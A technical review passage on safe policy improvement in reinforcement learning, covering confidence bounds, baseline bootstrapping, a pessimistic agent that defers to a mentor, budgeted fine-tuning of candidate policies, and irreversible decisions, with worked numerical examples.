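The strictest version uses a bound from the same researchers' *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), which does not assume normal errors. In Mountain Car, a standard simulated driving task, it needed 900 recorded attempts to improve the policy, or 400 when the algorithm also limited how far the candidate could move from the current policy. An approximate bound based on resampling could work with as few as 50. In these tests, fewer than 0.6 per cent of decisions to accept a policy were wrong, compared with the 5 per cent allowed.

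The risk of accepting a bad policy grows as an organisation repeats the procedure. The 2015 paper put the chance of accepting at least one in k rounds at no more than 2δ, but *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to kδ. With δ = 0.05 and a test every month, the limit for a year is 60 per cent. The guarantee also assumes that the process producing the records does not change.

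### Copying current practice where records are thin

A single test of the whole policy can reject a candidate because of a few poorly recorded actions. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, apply the fallback to each action separately. If an action has fewer records than a threshold in some state, the new policy takes it exactly as often as the current policy does. The remaining probability goes to the well-recorded action with the highest estimate. In their example, two of four actions are below the threshold:

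| Action | Records | Estimated value | Current policy | New policy | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Too few | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | Enough | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Enough | 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | Too few | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Picking the highest estimate would mean always taking action 4. The new policy keeps taking it 20 per cent of the time, so it still produces records of that action. The variant may take a rare action less often than the current policy, but never more often. Neither version takes an action that the current policy never takes.

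Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is worth at most ζ less than the current one, where

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2SA\,2^{S}}{\delta}}-\text{estimated gain}.$$

Here N is the threshold, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and V_max is the largest possible total reward. The proof covers the main method but not the variant.

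The guarantee needs an enormous amount of data. One of their tests uses a grid with 25 squares, four actions, γ = 0.95 and a largest reward of 1. With δ = 0.05, the threshold would have to be about 33 million records for each action in each square to reduce the first term to 0.1. Some of their runs used a threshold of 20, which makes that term 128, although no policy in the grid can lose more than 1. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also calls the data requirement for such guarantees substantial.

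The method performed far better than this bound suggests. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets from the grid and looked at the worst 1 per cent of results as well as the average. On average, picking the highest estimate beat the current policy, but it sometimes produced disastrous policies, even from large datasets, because it relied on actions recorded only once or twice. The variant outperformed the current policy even in its worst 1 per cent of runs. Another method, which planned for the worst plausible model, had no such fallback. It learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where records were most plentiful, and never headed for the goal.

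Falling back on the current policy helps more when that policy is good. In randomly generated problems where it was already very good, every method without this fallback sometimes produced a much worse policy. Where the current policy was poor, picking the highest estimate was among the best methods for both average results and safety, and copying the current policy limited improvement on small datasets.

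### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

The agent that Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* is meant to refuse unprecedented actions. They wanted to prevent failures that its designers could not describe in advance. Unlike a policy learned from a fixed set of records, the agent keeps learning as it acts, and it can hand any decision to a mentor, such as a person. At each step it does the following:

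1. It updates the probability of every world model it considers, using everything that has happened so far.
2. It collects the most probable models until together they have more than a chosen share β of the probability.
3. It finds the policy whose lowest predicted value under any of these models is highest.
4. It decides whether to follow that policy or let the mentor choose the next action.

Suppose the agent has three world models and must choose between a familiar action and a new one:

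| World model | Probability | Value of familiar action | Value of new action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.07 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0 |

With β = 0.95, the agent needs to consider only models A and B. The new action is worth at least 0.8 under both, so the agent takes it. With β = 0.98, the agent must also consider model C, and it takes the familiar action. A Bayesian who maximised the average would take the new action in either case, because its average value is 0.87.

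To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent randomly draws one world model and one model of the mentor, according to their current probabilities. It then calculates the value of following that mentor in that world. If that value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, the agent defers and the mentor acts. For example, if the mentor's value is 0.8, the agent's is 0.6 and the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the agent defers 10 per cent of the time. The agent always defers when its worst-case value is zero.

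Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the models the agent considers. They prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually either exceeds the mentor's or falls short by at most an arbitrarily small amount, and the chance that the agent defers to the mentor approaches zero.

Their safety theorem concerns any event E that a program could recognise within certain limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own action is at least

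$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

where w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world μ. The constant c_E comes from an imaginary world that behaves exactly like the true one until E happens and then gives no reward ever again. It is the prior probability of this imaginary world divided by that of the true one.

Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the two worlds, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at c_E. If β is high enough, the agent always includes the imaginary world among its models. Any policy that would cause E at once then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another policy or defers, even if nobody has described E or knows that it is dangerous.

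The required caution can be extreme. If the true world's probability, w(μ), is 0.01 and c_E is 0.001, a 95 per cent guarantee needs a β of 0.9999995. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor make many decisions first, so that the agent learns more about the true world. If that raised w(μ) to 0.5, a β of 0.999975 would be enough.

### Whether the agent can surpass its mentor

The safety theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing the first disaster of some kind may also avoid being the first to cure a disease. As β approaches 1, the chance that the agent ever takes an action the mentor would never take in that situation also approaches zero, if a program can identify such actions within the same limits.

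The agent can still improve on the mentor by choosing some of the mentor's own actions more often. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, at any level of pessimism. The agent could also play a move that a human mentor would play once in 10,000 times, like AlphaGo's move 37, but it would need strong enough evidence to favour the move under every model in its set.

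Cohen and Hutter expect the agent to do modestly better than a human mentor in complex settings. They argue that people often miss patterns they could be 99 per cent certain of from their own observations, and that a 99 per cent pessimistic agent could use these patterns. Their argument is informal, and they ran no experiments.

The design has other drawbacks. Calculating with such a large set of world models is impractical, and the performance theorems do not establish how long the agent takes to match its mentor. The agent also does not protect against the mentor's mistakes, since the safety theorem does not rule out the mentor causing the event.

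### Spending a small budget of trials

Real trials can show whether an untested strategy works, which neither a fallback nor a mentor can do if nobody has tried it. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai study how to divide a limited number of trials among policies already trained on logged data in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Each trial can measure a policy or improve it through further training (fine-tuning). The aim is to find the best policy before the trials run out.

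An example with two training methods illustrates the effect of the budget. Each round of the reliable method produces a policy worth 1 with probability 0.9, and otherwise one worth 0. Each round of the risky method produces a policy worth 3 with probability 0.1, one worth 2 with probability 0.1, and otherwise one worth 0. With one round, the reliable method is better, averaging 0.9 compared with 0.5. With three rounds, it is slightly better to start with the risky method and switch to the reliable one if the first attempt fails. With 20 rounds, the best policy from the risky method alone is worth about 2.86 on average, while the reliable method never produces one worth more than 1.

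A larger budget favours variable options because the user keeps only the best result. The calculation assumes that failed attempts do no harm beyond using up rounds.

In the full method, the program evaluates a policy after each round of fine-tuning, fits a straight line to its recent scores and forecasts its future score with a margin of error. It then fine-tunes the policy whose forecast is the fewest margins below the best score so far. Suppose that score is 50, policy A has a forecast of 45 with a margin of 2, and policy B has a forecast of 30 with a margin of 10. A's forecast is 2.5 margins below 50 and B's is 2 margins below, so the program fine-tunes B. A pessimist who subtracted one margin from each forecast would choose A, with 43 against B's 20.

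The paper includes a regret bound, but it is a lower limit on the regret of every selection method in an idealised case, not a guarantee for this one. If every policy's score in every round is an independent normal draw with standard deviation σ, the expected regret with K candidates and N rounds is at least

$$\sigma\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(K(N+1))}{\pi\ln 2}}-\sqrt{2\ln(N+1)}\right).$$

This limit is positive only when K is greater than (N + 1) to the power of about 3.36. (The paper gives the exponent as 1.95, which doesn't match its formula.) The experiments used 16 candidates and 200 rounds, for which the limit is negative and therefore uninformative. With 200 rounds, the limit would be positive only if there were more than 50 million candidates.

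Bozkurt and colleagues tested the method on simulated mazes, robot arms and walking robots. A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and a score of 100 matches the best policy that fine-tuning any candidate could have produced.

| Method | Average score, 1 million steps | Average score, 750,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random candidate, no fine-tuning | 16.3 | 16.4 |
| Highest-rated candidate, no fine-tuning | 28.6 | 28.9 |
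| Fine-tune one random candidate | 64.3 | 63.2 |
| Fine-tune all candidates equally | 63.1 | 60.8 |
| Choose actively | 82.3 | 76.6 |

A policy's value before fine-tuning was sometimes a poor guide to the value it could reach afterwards. In the mazes, the candidates were worse than random behaviour on average, but the active method reached 97.3. It did less well with the four-legged ant and a simulated swimmer, because their policies often improved little for many rounds and the method could use up its budget looking for one that improved faster. With the smaller budget, fine-tuning one random candidate beat the active method on several tasks.

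An earlier version of this work, *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues, 2026), used off-policy evaluation to decide which candidates to try first. The estimates were often inaccurate but still tended to be higher for better policies. The later version does not use these estimates.

Both versions end by picking the policy with the highest measured score, which can bring back the optimizer's curse. In the later experiments, every attempt at a task began from the same state, so chance probably had little effect on the scores. An organisation with noisier trials would need fresh data to estimate the chosen policy's value.

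### When trials cannot help

A trial is useful only if the decision-maker can recover from a failure. In the clinic with 100 patients and an old drug that cures half of them, testing the new drug on one patient was worthwhile if it had more than about a 1 per cent chance of curing everyone. Suppose instead that a failed test causes a resistant infection that makes the old drug useless for the other 99 patients. The test is then worthwhile only if the new drug has more than a 50 per cent chance of working, the same threshold as for giving it to everyone at once.

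*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) calls the general case the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One untried action leads permanently to a very good state and another to a very bad one, so no learning method can guarantee a good result without further assumptions. The bandit agent that tested an unfamiliar lever after deployment did well because it lost only one reward on a bad pull.

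Results can also arrive too late. Laroche and colleagues note that the outcome of a crop-management decision or a clinical test may not be known for years. If the clinic has to treat 90 of the other 99 patients before it learns the result, the new drug needs about a 9 per cent chance of working to justify the test. If it has to treat all 99 first, the threshold is 50 per cent again, because no patients are left to benefit from the result.

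Asking a mentor can replace dangerous trials if the mentor knows which actions are safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. They also give a method whose regret and rate of asking both approach zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn when mistakes are harmless. But a mentor who has never taken an action may know no more about its value than the algorithm does, so asking can prevent a disaster without revealing whether the rejected action was better.
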